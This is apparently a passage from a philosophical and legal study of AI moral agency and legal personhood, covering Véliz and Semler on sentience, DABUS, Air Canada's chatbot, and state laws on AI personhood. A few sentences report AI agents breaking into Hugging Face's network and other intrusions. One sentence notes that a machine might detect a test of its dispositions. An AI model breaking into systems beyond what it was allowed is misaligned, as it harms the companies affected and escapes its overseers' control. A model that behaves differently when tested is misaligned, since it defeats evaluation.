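The proposal about what the law should be also faces a difficulty, because legislators can have good reasons to recognise a person that has neither sapience nor sentience. Treating a ship as a person helps a shipyard get paid before the ship sails, and treating a river as one allows someone to object on its behalf to a discharge when no landowner will. The New Zealand Act also gave legal form to a relationship that earlier governments had ignored. Trusts, insurance and environmental agencies might achieve the same results, but choosing between them and legal personhood is a question of convenience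 and respect, which measuring sapience would not help to answer.

A defender can propose more narrowly that only beings with sapience and sentience should be legal persons for their own sake, while anything else may be a legal person for the sake of other people or their purposes. Kurki's bundle account allows this, since a ship's personhood may be only a set of rights and duties that human beings operate. But the narrower proposal still leaves out newborns, who can feel but cannot reason and whom the law should surely protect for their own sake. Dropping the sapience requirement would include them, but the proposal would then be about moral patients rather than moral agents.

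Legal personhood doesn't affect the claims about moral agency. If the Whanganui floods a farm, the farmer may claim on his insurance or complain about the council's flood defences. He might even sue the river, and its guardians would have to answer on its behalf, but he would have no reason to resent the river.

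## Whether a machine that feels nothing could be a moral agent

The reply that a company gets its agency from people who can feel would not work for a machine that reasoned and behaved like a decent person but had no feeling in any part of it. Nobody has built such a machine, but the mere possibility of one would be enough to refute the sentience requirement.

A hypothetical robot called Pim works in a care home. One night, hurrying to answer an alarm, it lifts Mr Lowe too quickly and bruises his arm. It tells the nurse what happened, tells Mr Lowe that it should have taken more care, apologises, and lifts everyone more gently from then on. It would have admitted the mistake even if nobody could have found out. Pim has no experiences of any kind. A human carer would deserve some blame for the bruise, and the question is whether Pim does.

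### The moral zombie

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. She grants that we can imagine one giving to charity or betraying a friend, but this shows only that something without feelings can do good or harm, as hurricanes already do. Her argument that a zombie would not be a moral agent runs roughly like this:

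1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must have felt pain.
2. To value anything, one must be able to feel.
3. To act for a moral reason, one must understand what is at stake for others and value it.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
5. So nothing that cannot feel is a moral agent.

The first premise does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like. Véliz supports the second premise by saying that the "values" of an unfeeling AI system are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

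Véliz illustrates the third with a robot that sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. She thinks the woman's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it does not know how aching arms feel and has no wish to relieve them. It is only following an instruction. The same might be true of a zombie that steps off someone's foot when she says it hurts.

Either of the first two premises, combined with the third and fourth, would be enough for the conclusion. A critic who accepts the rest of the argument therefore has to answer both.

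Véliz also warns that if people blamed machines, those who design, commission, install and check an algorithm would escape blame for the harm it does, and would have less reason to be careful. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges by looking for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. She adds that punishing a robot, for instance by locking it in a cell, would be "mere staging", because losing freedom can punish only a being that values it.

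The warning is sensible, but it doesn't show that a machine can't be a moral agent, since a belief can be true even if the wrong people find it convenient. Blaming one party also doesn't always excuse another. If a clerk falsifies the accounts on a manager's orders, both are guilty. Likewise, the care home might be at fault for giving Pim too many residents even if Pim was also at fault for rushing. The claim about punishment depends on the second premise, because if Pim could value something without feeling, a court could punish Pim by taking that thing away.

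### Agents without minds

One way to avoid Véliz's conclusion is to require much less of a moral agent, as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders did when they defended "mind-less morality" in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a direct prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no feelings, beliefs or intentions.

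On Floridi and Sanders's account, a program that allocates hospital beds and learns from the results could be a moral agent. If it left a dying patient in a corridor, they would call it accountable, meaning it was the source of the harm, but not responsible, because responsibility also requires the right kind of intentions. The hospital could correct or delete the program without deciding whether it deserved blame.

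Véliz replies that tornadoes also act without human help. The comparison is a little unfair, since tornadoes do not learn. Her better objection is that calling someone a moral agent implies that others can praise or blame them for what they do, so Floridi and Sanders are wrong to separate moral agency from praise and blame. Semler agrees with Floridi and Sanders that a moral agent need not be conscious, but she finds their account highly revisionary. She finds it hard to see how something with no beliefs at all could have moral obligations.

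Both are right that this notion of agency is thin. The notion may help engineers trace unintended harm, but the hospital program does not act for moral reasons and nobody could fairly resent it, so the program is not a counterexample to the sentience requirement. Pim might be one, because it appears to meet the more demanding definition in full.

### Four capacities without consciousness

Semler keeps the demanding definition and argues that a machine could meet it. She asks whether each of four capacities that moral agents need could exist in something without experiences. She allows the machine what philosophers call access consciousness, which means only that its information is available for uses such as memory and reasoning.

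On the standard view, action requires mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Most beliefs have no particular feel. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she need not experience believing it. Desires can also lack a feel, as when a teacher wants a marker to write on the board but doesn't crave it. On a popular account, a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Pim could have a desire in this sense. It could want Mr Lowe to be warm, believe that a blanket would warm him, and so fetch one.

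Moral concepts such as pain and wrongness look more closely tied to experience. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She could use colour words correctly, but he thinks she would miss the connection between colours and moods, because it depends on how colours look. Semler answers that she still has the concept of red and can learn that blue calms people, and even why. Pim could likewise know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain keeps them awake, and that causing it is usually wrong. It would not know what pain feels like, but Semler thinks it could still know its obligations.

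For Semler, responsiveness to moral reasons is the ability to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and decide differently if the reasons change. Pim notices that Mr Lowe bruises easily, counts this as a reason to lift him slowly, and would lift him faster if the building were on fire. Véliz thinks that an agent must also "feel the pull" of a reason. Semler accepts that feelings often make people quicker and better at moral decisions, but points out that they can also mislead, as when a nurse who is fond of one resident neglects another who needs her more.

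Véliz also argues that programmers can give a machine only stand-ins for moral reasons. A robot that had to avoid making people cry would wrongly refuse to vaccinate a child, and no list of exceptions would be complete. This is a good objection to counting a robot that follows a list of rules as a moral agent. But as Semler says of a similar argument, the problem is how engineers have programmed the machine, not whether it is conscious.

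Someone could follow a moral rulebook without moral understanding, which requires grasping why the rules are right. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. These are reasoning abilities, and none obviously requires experience.

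Semler adds that moral understanding always extends beyond our own experience. Someone who has only been sad does not know what severe depression is like, and nobody knows what an octopus feels when it suffers. We can still understand why depression matters and why it is wrong to hurt an octopus.

However, everyone in these examples has felt something, and Véliz claims only that an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to start from. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so Semler's own claim is partly speculative. But she fairly asks why a little first-hand pain should matter so much. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone learns how bad they are mostly from what her patients say and do, and remembering a toothache adds little. Pim could learn from the same evidence. Véliz's first premise therefore looks doubtful, at least if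 an agent needs only enough understanding to know what it ought to do.

### What would move it to act

Pim might understand all this and still not care, like the imaginary psychopath. People often help because it feels good, or because they would feel guilty if they didn't, and Pim has neither motive.

Semler answers that moral motivation can't always depend on such rewards. If it did, everyone who helped a stranger would really be pursuing pleasant feelings, and most philosophers reject that view. They think people sometimes help for the other person's sake, or because it is right. An unfeeling agent could want others to do well too. Semler suggests it might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

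The first part of this answer proves less than Semler needs, because feelings can be essential to a motive without being its goal. A father who runs into traffic to save his son is not seeking a pleasant feeling, but his fear for the boy may still be part of caring about him. Semler's answer therefore depends entirely on the claim that an unfeeling machine could want someone else to be well off, in a sense of "want" that matters morally.

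Semler says that even if she has not proved her conclusion, she has shifted the burden of proof to those who think a moral agent must be conscious. They should now say which necessary capacity Pim lacks, or why Pim's version of it is not good enough. She accepts that this will not persuade people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central place, as Strawson's does.

### Rawls's two moral powers

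Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a similar conclusion from political philosophy. They start from John Rawls, who asked how people who disagree deeply about religion and morality could live together on fair terms. Rawls wanted an account of the person that all reasonable citizens could accept, so he avoided contested theories about the mind or the soul. He held that anyone with two "moral powers" is a full and equal member of society:

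- *A capacity for a sense of justice.* A person can understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them.
- *A capacity for a conception of the good.* A person can form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile.

The capacity for a sense of justice is close to moral agency. Understanding and applying fair terms are matters of reasoning, but acting *from* them seems to require a particular kind of motive. A man who pays his taxes only because he fears an audit acts in accordance with the rules, not from them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls cared about reliability. The man who fears an audit will cheat as soon as it is safe, whereas a committed citizen will keep paying. A machine could have the citizen's reliable disposition without feeling anything. Engineers could test for it by simulating situations in which fair rules no longer suited the machine,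 though a clever machine might detect the test.

A conception of the good need not be about feelings either. An artist may think her life has gone well if she makes great paintings, however unhappy they make her. A machine might similarly aim to advance science or help the poor. An obvious objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a machine that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls gave citizens authority over their own ends and did not weigh their claims by the strength of their feelings. They think it would be overbearing to tell an agent that the aims it has chosen cannot be good for it. But telling a machine this is overbearing only if the machine can have a good of its own, which the objection denies.

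Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses to the idea that Rawls's account could include unfeeling machines:

- *Revise.* Add a sentience requirement to the account while trying to keep it neutral between theories of the mind.
- *Reject.* Give up the account for one that openly relies on a contested theory of what persons are.
- *Extend.* Treat such machines as persons on the same terms as human beings.
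- *Rethink.* Treat them as persons, but work out afresh what humans and machines would owe one another.

They think all four may be defensible and tentatively favour the last. Machines might be able to copy themselves, merge, and return to an earlier state, so simply extending human rights to them would cause problems. If a machine made a thousand copies of itself before an election, it is not clear how many votes it should have.

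Their most vivid argument against revising the account concerns a machine that has both moral powers but no feelings. Engineers upgrade it so that it feels about as much as a shrimp does. If the account required sentience, this small change would raise the machine from the status of a chair to that of a citizen, which seems absurd. The argument is not decisive, because a small addition can matter a great deal when everything else is in place, as when a contract needs only one more signature.

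A better argument concerns fairness. Suppose machines with both powers had worked beside us for years and kept every rule, and humans then took everything the machines had helped produce, claiming that the machines lacked *real* understanding. The humans would have to explain what real understanding would have added to the machines' work or conduct. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that the humans could.

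This argument strongly supports not making citizenship depend on a theory of consciousness, but it is weaker against the sentience requirement, which concerns who can act for moral reasons and deserve blame. Rawls's account is neutral on theories of the mind so that people who disagree about them can share a state. A citizen could therefore accept Pim as an equal under the law and still privately believe that a thing like Pim can neither wrong anyone nor be wronged.

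### Whether valuing takes feeling

The dispute depends on Véliz's second premise, that nothing can value without feeling. If the premise is true, Pim has no real concern for Mr Lowe, and the machines in Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument have goals but don't care about anything. Most of the case against Pim fails if the premise is false and an unfeeling machine could also understand harm well enough.

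Véliz calls her view Humean. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that a passion or sentiment is also needed. If he was right, Pim needs something besides beliefs, but it doesn't have to feel this extra thing, since the kind of desire Semler describes would also be enough. Hume also thought that some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel.

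A defender can reply that desires of this kind are too easy to have. A chess program has states that combine with information about the board to produce moves, but hardly anyone thinks it values winning. Pim's concern for Mr Lowe may be only a more complicated version of the same thing. But unlike the chess program, Pim can say why Mr Lowe's comfort counts, weigh it against other people's needs, and notice when it has given that comfort too little weight. The two sides disagree about whether these abilities are enough for valuing.

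Human examples can't settle whether a machine that feels nothing could be a moral agent. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing as she turns a patient to prevent bedsores, yet she does it for his sake. Véliz can reply that the nurse has felt concern before and that her values come from that concern. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's non-discrimination principles don't settle the question either, because they compare beings that have the same conscious experience.

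The zombie is more awkward for Véliz because, by definition, its brain does everything a person's brain does. When a woman imagines hurting a friend, flinches and holds back, her zombie twin flinches and holds back too. If such a twin is possible, feeling is not needed to guide conduct, and the premise has to rest on the idea that conduct without feeling doesn't count as valuing. That may be the right way to use "value", but Véliz would then need to explain why moral agency requires valuing in that sense.

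Blame might explain why moral agency would require sentience. Mr Lowe's daughter is angry about the bruise, and Pim apologises to her. When she learns that Pim feels nothing, she may find the apology hollow, because she wanted whoever had hurt her father to feel bad about it. If fair blame must aim at such remorse, the sentience requirement is true. But perhaps she mainly wanted the culprit to see what it had done wrong and take more care, which Pim has done.

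The second view seems closer to how people ordinarily treat one another, since they often accept a stiff apology if better behaviour follows. Pim is therefore a plausible but inconclusive counterexample to the sentience requirement, because someone who is sure that remorse must hurt still has no reason to change her mind.

### What algorithms could not do in 2021

Véliz supported her argument with a list of things algorithms could not do. The list fits language-model agents much less well than it fitted the software she had in mind, which picked job candidates, filtered spam or played chess. These agents are large language models inside other software that lets them plan, remember and use tools. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples.

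In 2021, Véliz wrote that people could only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. A sentence of plain English can now often change what an AI agent does. If an agent is about to email every customer on a list and its user points out that some of them have asked the company not to contact them, it may well leave those people out, though nobody has reprogrammed it.

Véliz also said that algorithms could not assess the goals people gave them. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, the leading models can identify what matters morally in an unfamiliar case and reason from it to a judgement. Some also follow long documents that describe a character and its values rather than listing forbidden acts. Unlike the software in Véliz's example, a model of this kind could object to a request to find poor people for an overpriced college.

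Her claim that algorithms need someone else to set their goals has held up better, though it now applies to less of what they do. Given little more than an instruction to find a vulnerability, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. A person still set the goal, but most employees also get their tasks from someone else.

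It is harder to say whether such systems respond to moral reasons or only produce the right words. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that ChatGPT at best acts in accordance with moral reasons, not for them. During its training, people ranked possible answers, and it learned to give the kind they preferred. It avoids sexist answers, but it would have given them if people had ranked them highly. Semler compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

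Upbringing shapes people too, and a boy whose parents praised cruelty might well grow up cruel. Semler replies that children later learn to reflect critically on moral principles, which systems trained this way did not seem able to do. Her thesis dates from January 2025 and discusses chatbots, so extending her reply to the agents of 2026 would require new evidence.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who are familiar with those agents, still think that present systems lack both moral powers. The models know a great deal about ethics but are too inconsistent to turn that knowledge into wise conduct. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite tests by Daniel Kilov and colleagues in which language models' moral reasoning was at least as good as people's when the morally important facts of a case were clear, but worse when they were not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also call it fanciful that a present system could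 pursue a view of the good as a person does over a lifetime. They expect machines to acquire the two powers only if engineers deliberately design them to.

None of this shows whether any of these systems can feel. But Véliz held that algorithms could not govern themselves or answer for what they did mainly because they lacked sentience. Each ability on her list that a machine gains without feeling makes that explanation less convincing. She could reply that the machine only imitates the ability, but people could not check that by watching what the machine does, as they could with her claims in 2021.

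## AI systems before courts and legislatures

Judges have decided narrow questions about AI, such as who can be named as the inventor on a patent and whether an airline must honour what its chatbot told a customer. They have not had to decide whether a machine like Pim, the care robot that feels nothing, deserves blame. Legislators have gone further and passed laws about what legal status an AI system can have, often because they worry about who will pay when one causes harm.

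### An inventor called DABUS

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience"). In 2018 he applied for British patents on a food container with a crinkled surface and an emergency light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. He said that DABUS had invented both, and he claimed the patents as the owner of DABUS.

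In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Thaler's claim to patents for inventions he attributed to his AI system, DABUS. Lord Kitchin held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. He also held that Thaler had no right to the inventions through owning DABUS, because the kind of rule that gives a cow's owner her calf applies only to physical things. The judges assumed that DABUS had produced the ideas, so the result did not depend on what it could do. Kitchin added that Thaler might well have succeeded if he had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool.

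The American patent case also depended on the meaning of the word "individual". Gervais (2023) explains in *Not Quite Like Us?* that the US Patent Act uses this word for an inventor, and that the Supreme Court had already said it ordinarily means a human being. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, applied that reading in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) and said it did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

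An Australian judge reached the opposite result in 2021, partly by reasoning that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can mean a person or a machine that does a certain job. A larger panel reversed his decision the next year. South Africa granted Thaler a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine whether an application qualifies for one.

### A picture without an author

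Thaler also tried to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that he said another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court in Washington agreed, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the appeals court, inferred what Congress meant by "author" from the rest of the Copyright Act. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. It can pass to a widow or a child, and an owner transfers it by signing a document. These rules make little sense for a machine. Millett added that joint authors must intend to combine their contributions, and that machines have no minds and intend nothing.

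That remark is the closest any of these rulings comes to discussing sapience. But Millett heard no evidence about the Creativity Machine's mind, and she used the point only as one of several clues to what "author" means. She mentioned Data, the intelligent android in *Star Trek*, and left the question of such machines to Congress. A company can count as the author of its employees' work even though it has no mind apart from theirs, but Millett answered that the Act only says the employer is "considered" the author.

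Under Britain's 1988 copyright statute, by contrast, the legal author of a computer-generated work with no human author is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. Thaler would have had a much better claim to his picture under that rule, even though the same machine would have made it.

None of Thaler's cases supports or undermines the sapience requirement. The courts read "inventor" and "author" as excluding a machine without testing its intelligence, and inventing a food container is not a moral achievement. Gervais wants judges to have a better answer if a machine like DABUS ever asks them why it can't be an inventor. He bases his answer on sapience, meaning the particular way reason and emotion interact in a human brain and body. By that definition, a machine could be sapient only in a different way, no matter how intelligent it was. He finds sentience less useful for telling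 humans from machines because other animals feel too. However, he cites a survey in which American law professors accepted sentience as a reasonable basis for letting an AI system bring a case.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within ninety days. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chat and followed the advice, but Air Canada refused his claim because its policy, set out on another page, did not allow claims after travel.

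In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia over inaccurate information from its chatbot. According to Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Air Canada told the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The airline's argument did not go quite that far. It denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, a suggestion he found remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

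Rivers did not need to ask what the chatbot understood. If a human clerk had given the same advice, the airline would normally have been liable even though the clerk could think and feel, so finding that the chatbot was a thinking being would probably not have spared Air Canada liability. The decision binds no other court, but it shows that ordinary law can hold a company responsible for its chatbot without a theory of machine minds.

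Schneier thinks AI companies want their systems' output to count as human speech when they claim rights, but as the machine's own act when someone assigns blame. For example, when Character.AI was sued for wrongful death over its chatbot, it argued that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that the law on defective products did not apply because it was offering a service. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument in May 2025.

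In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schneier notes that no person at OpenAI explicitly chose that act, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed other intrusions. The companies had to answer for the intrusions. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Nobody treated the agents as defendants, and doing so would have had little point because they had no money or careers to lose.

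### California's rule against blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants from using an argument like Air Canada's. According to the National Law Review, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a landlord uses an AI system to answer messages about repairs. A tenant reports a smell of gas, the system tells her not to worry, and the gas explodes and injures her. The landlord can't defend himself by saying that the system made its own decision. The tenant must still prove her case, for example by showing that he was careless to let software handle emergencies and that this led to her injury. He can argue that nobody could have foreseen the system's answer, or that someone else was partly at fault.

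The rule removes an excuse without making anyone automatically liable, and it applies even if the excuse is true. If Pim existed and deserved blame for bruising Mr Lowe, a care home in California still could not use that as a defence. The statute is therefore a decision about who bears a loss, like the rule that made the Massachusetts nurse's patient pay. It is not evidence about whether a machine could be a moral agent.

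### Electronic persons in Europe

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to prepare rules on robots. The resolution asked the Commission to study several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

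Members of the Parliament were mostly concerned with robots that learn from experience, because an injury caused by one might be hard to trace to a particular person's mistake. Their working description of a smart robot included autonomy, a physical body and the ability to adapt, but not feeling. An electronic person would have been something like the digital *peculium*, backed by a fund and with a legal identity that victims could sue.

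The EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, objected that this would create a moral hazard. Manufacturers would have less reason to make robots safe if the robots had to pay for accidents. In 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter, which accused the Parliament of overrating the robots of the day. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model:

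- Human personhood would bring human rights with it, such as dignity and a right to pay.
- A company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it, and so does a trust.

The second point is weaker than the first. If a robot's maker managed its fund, the robot would also have a human acting for it, as an idol or a river does. The complaint about moral hazard is stronger, because a manufacturer could put a small sum into each robot and leave seriously injured people mostly uncompensated.

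The Commission never proposed electronic personality. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that it was unnecessary, because people or existing legal entities could be held responsible for harm caused by AI. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems had neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU instead adopted a directive that treats software as a product and makes its manufacturers liable for defects. The directive applies to products sold from December 2026.

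### American states that rule out AI persons

No American state had granted AI systems legal personhood, but legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to forbid it since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of a study of these bills. Four of the bills have become law.

| State | Status | What it says about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | Enacted 2022 | AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects cannot have personhood |
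| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | AI cannot be a legal person |
| Utah | Enacted 2024 | No part of the government may recognise AI as a legal person |
| Tennessee | Enacted 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House, 94 to 2, in March 2026 | AI cannot have personhood |
| Missouri | Committee hearings in 2026 | AI is "non-sentient" and cannot own property, marry or direct a company |
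| Ohio | Proposed | AI does not count as conscious or self-aware |
| Washington and South Carolina | Proposed | AI is on a list of things that cannot be persons, copied from Utah's law |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability |

Ohio's bill is unlikely to pass soon. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers would probably not pass any AI rules by their December deadline.

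The sponsors had very different reasons. Idaho's law was mainly about land and water. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said that campaigners across the country wanted personhood for nonhuman entities in order to limit access to natural resources, according to Deseret News. In Washington, Representative Hunter Abell introduced his bill a few months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that he called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". His list of things that can't be persons also includes the weather. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes the laws in Idaho and Utah as a backlash against movements to widen personhood, and AI seems to have been caught up in that backlash.

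Other sponsors did have machines in mind. Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's law, told Bloomberg Law that AI was "going to be the future" and that people's rights needed protection from it (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) shows that the sponsors in Tennessee worried about robots as chief executives.

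The most common argument, made by both Republicans and Democrats, concerns blame. Cody Maynard, the Republican sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". He feared that a company could blame its self-driving car for a crash, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky, wants to prevent people from escaping criminal responsibility by using AI to commit a crime, as Buczek (2026) reports in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

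This fear is reasonable, but a ban on personhood does little about it. Air Canada lost without any such law, because the tribunal had no reason to think its chatbot was a person. California's rule deals with the excuse directly. A ban also leaves open who should pay, which Missouri's bill would address by making the owner or user responsible for any harm. That could be unfair to a user who had no way of knowing that the software was defective. At a hearing in March, a business group also objected that the bill's definitions were unclear enough to invite lawsuits, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

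### Declaring a machine unconscious

None of the four enacted laws makes personhood depend on what an entity can think or feel. Idaho's statute, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, expressly lets existing corporations remain legal persons, although a corporation itself feels nothing. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah have also declared embryos people. An early embryo has neither sapience nor sentience. These laws are further counterexamples to the descriptive half of the legal claim.

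The bills in Ohio and Missouri declare that AI systems lack consciousness or sentience, but provide no way of testing whether this is true. When asked how he could be sure that no AI would ever have an inner life, the Ohio sponsor answered "imago dei", the belief that God made human beings in his image. He thinks moral agency comes from bearing that image. On his view, a machine could reason and feel exactly as we do and still not be a moral agent, so he also rejects the claim that sapience and sentience are sufficient for moral agency.

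Even so, the wording of these bills suggests that their sponsors connect sentience with personhood, since they would otherwise have no reason to deny both in the same statute. They seem to expect that a feeling machine would have a claim to rights, and to want to rule out that claim in advance. This is some evidence of how people ordinarily think about moral patients, but very little evidence of how they think about moral agents, because the bills are about what we might owe the machine.

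Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review makes the best case against such declarations. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some kind of inner experience within ten years. None of the bills expires or requires a new review of the evidence. Rost suggests that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. He also mentions Britain, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops.

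Legislatures can repeal these bans, but repeal needs a majority willing to spend time on the rights of machines, while an expiry date would force legislators to revisit the question. In the meantime, courts could not help if the bans are valid. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law for this reason, arguing in a pending case that it breaches the separation of powers. The group's strategy for chimpanzees and elephants depends on judges being free to decide who is a person.

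### Delaware's company without people

Delaware is considering a law that would give an AI system many of a person's powers without calling it a person. The law would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", which an AI agent would run with no directors, managers or employees. State officials announced the draft in the summer of 2026, and legislators are due to take it up in January 2027.

Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) and WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* describe the main terms:

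1. A person or another company becomes the new company's only member and puts money into it.
2. The AI agent runs the business. The company can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, but it cannot be a bank.
3. The agent keeps a log of what it does, and the company must tell the people it deals with that they are dealing with an autonomous entity.
4. If the company can't pay its debts, the member owes nothing more, unless it failed to keep the company adequately funded or used it to commit fraud or break the law.
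5. A committee of officials decides which companies may take part in a trial lasting thirty months.

The company would be the legal person, and the AI agent would manage it. It would be hard to say that such a company gets its agency from members who can feel, because its only member might be another company and no human would need to take part in the daily decisions. If the business cheated a customer, the law could hold the company liable without settling whether there was any moral agent to blame.

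Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said that officials were "trying to define where exactly liability lands" for AI-run companies. James Comer, a Republican congressman, fears that such companies could shield AI developers and investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Gervais and Nay (2023) pointed out in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* that some states already allow a limited liability company with no human owner, for instance when all the partners have died, and that an AI system could run one. Nay now heads Norm AI, the firm working with Delaware on its proposal.

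### Who pays when a thousand companies share a fault

Limited liability protects a company's owners by leaving some losses with the victims. In ordinary companies, this encourages people to invest in useful but risky businesses. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca argues that companies made of software would disrupt this trade-off.

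Companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many. If the law requires each company to hold $50,000, an owner with 200 companies has put up $10 million altogether, but someone injured by one of them can claim against only that company's $50,000.

The companies may also all run on the same model. Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent, as when a few houses in a city burn down each year. If a single defect makes 200 companies fail on the same day, nobody is left in the pool to pay. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but Zucca says that under current rules it bears only a small part of the loss.

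Copying the rules for insurers, who must hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in 200, would also not be enough. A developer under such a rule might save nothing by preventing a disaster that happens once in 500 years, because the rule doesn't require capital for events that rare. Zucca would therefore add up the liabilities of all the companies under one owner's control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and ensure that they can pay.

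This seems right, and it applies to Delaware's plan whatever one thinks about machine minds. Requiring the member to provide adequate funds is a start, but a sum that looks adequate for one company may be far too small if hundreds of others can fail for the same reason.

### The rights monster

Hoel and Aguirre have a broader objection to Delaware's plan. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) considers two ways an AI system might become a legal person. It could deserve that status in its own right, as human beings do, or the law could grant that status for convenience, as it does for companies.

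Of the proposals about AI and the law, Hoel and Aguirre's account of the first route is the closest to the theory of sapience and sentience. They tie human personhood to rational, intelligent beings who are each a single, lasting subject of good and bad experiences, so reasoning and feeling are not enough on their own. They doubt that present AI systems are conscious, but think that even if the systems are conscious, they are too much like swarms to qualify. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and it is hard to say which of them, if any, is the person.

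As a test for individuals, this account has the usual difficulty with newborns, who are not rational. But unlike a simple test of sentience, it explains why a machine that felt something might still not be a person. It concerns who deserves rights, so it doesn't show that a swarm could never act for moral reasons.

They argue against the second route on the grounds that almost any rights would lead to more. Hoel adds in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) that an AI system running a company could use the rights companies have gained over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. An obvious reply is that companies have long been legal persons and still can't vote. Hoel answers that AI systems are easier to mistake for people and can argue for their own rights. He could also point out that Delaware cannot take away rights that federal courts have found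 in the Constitution, so a state that meant to give its new companies only a few rights might end up giving them many.

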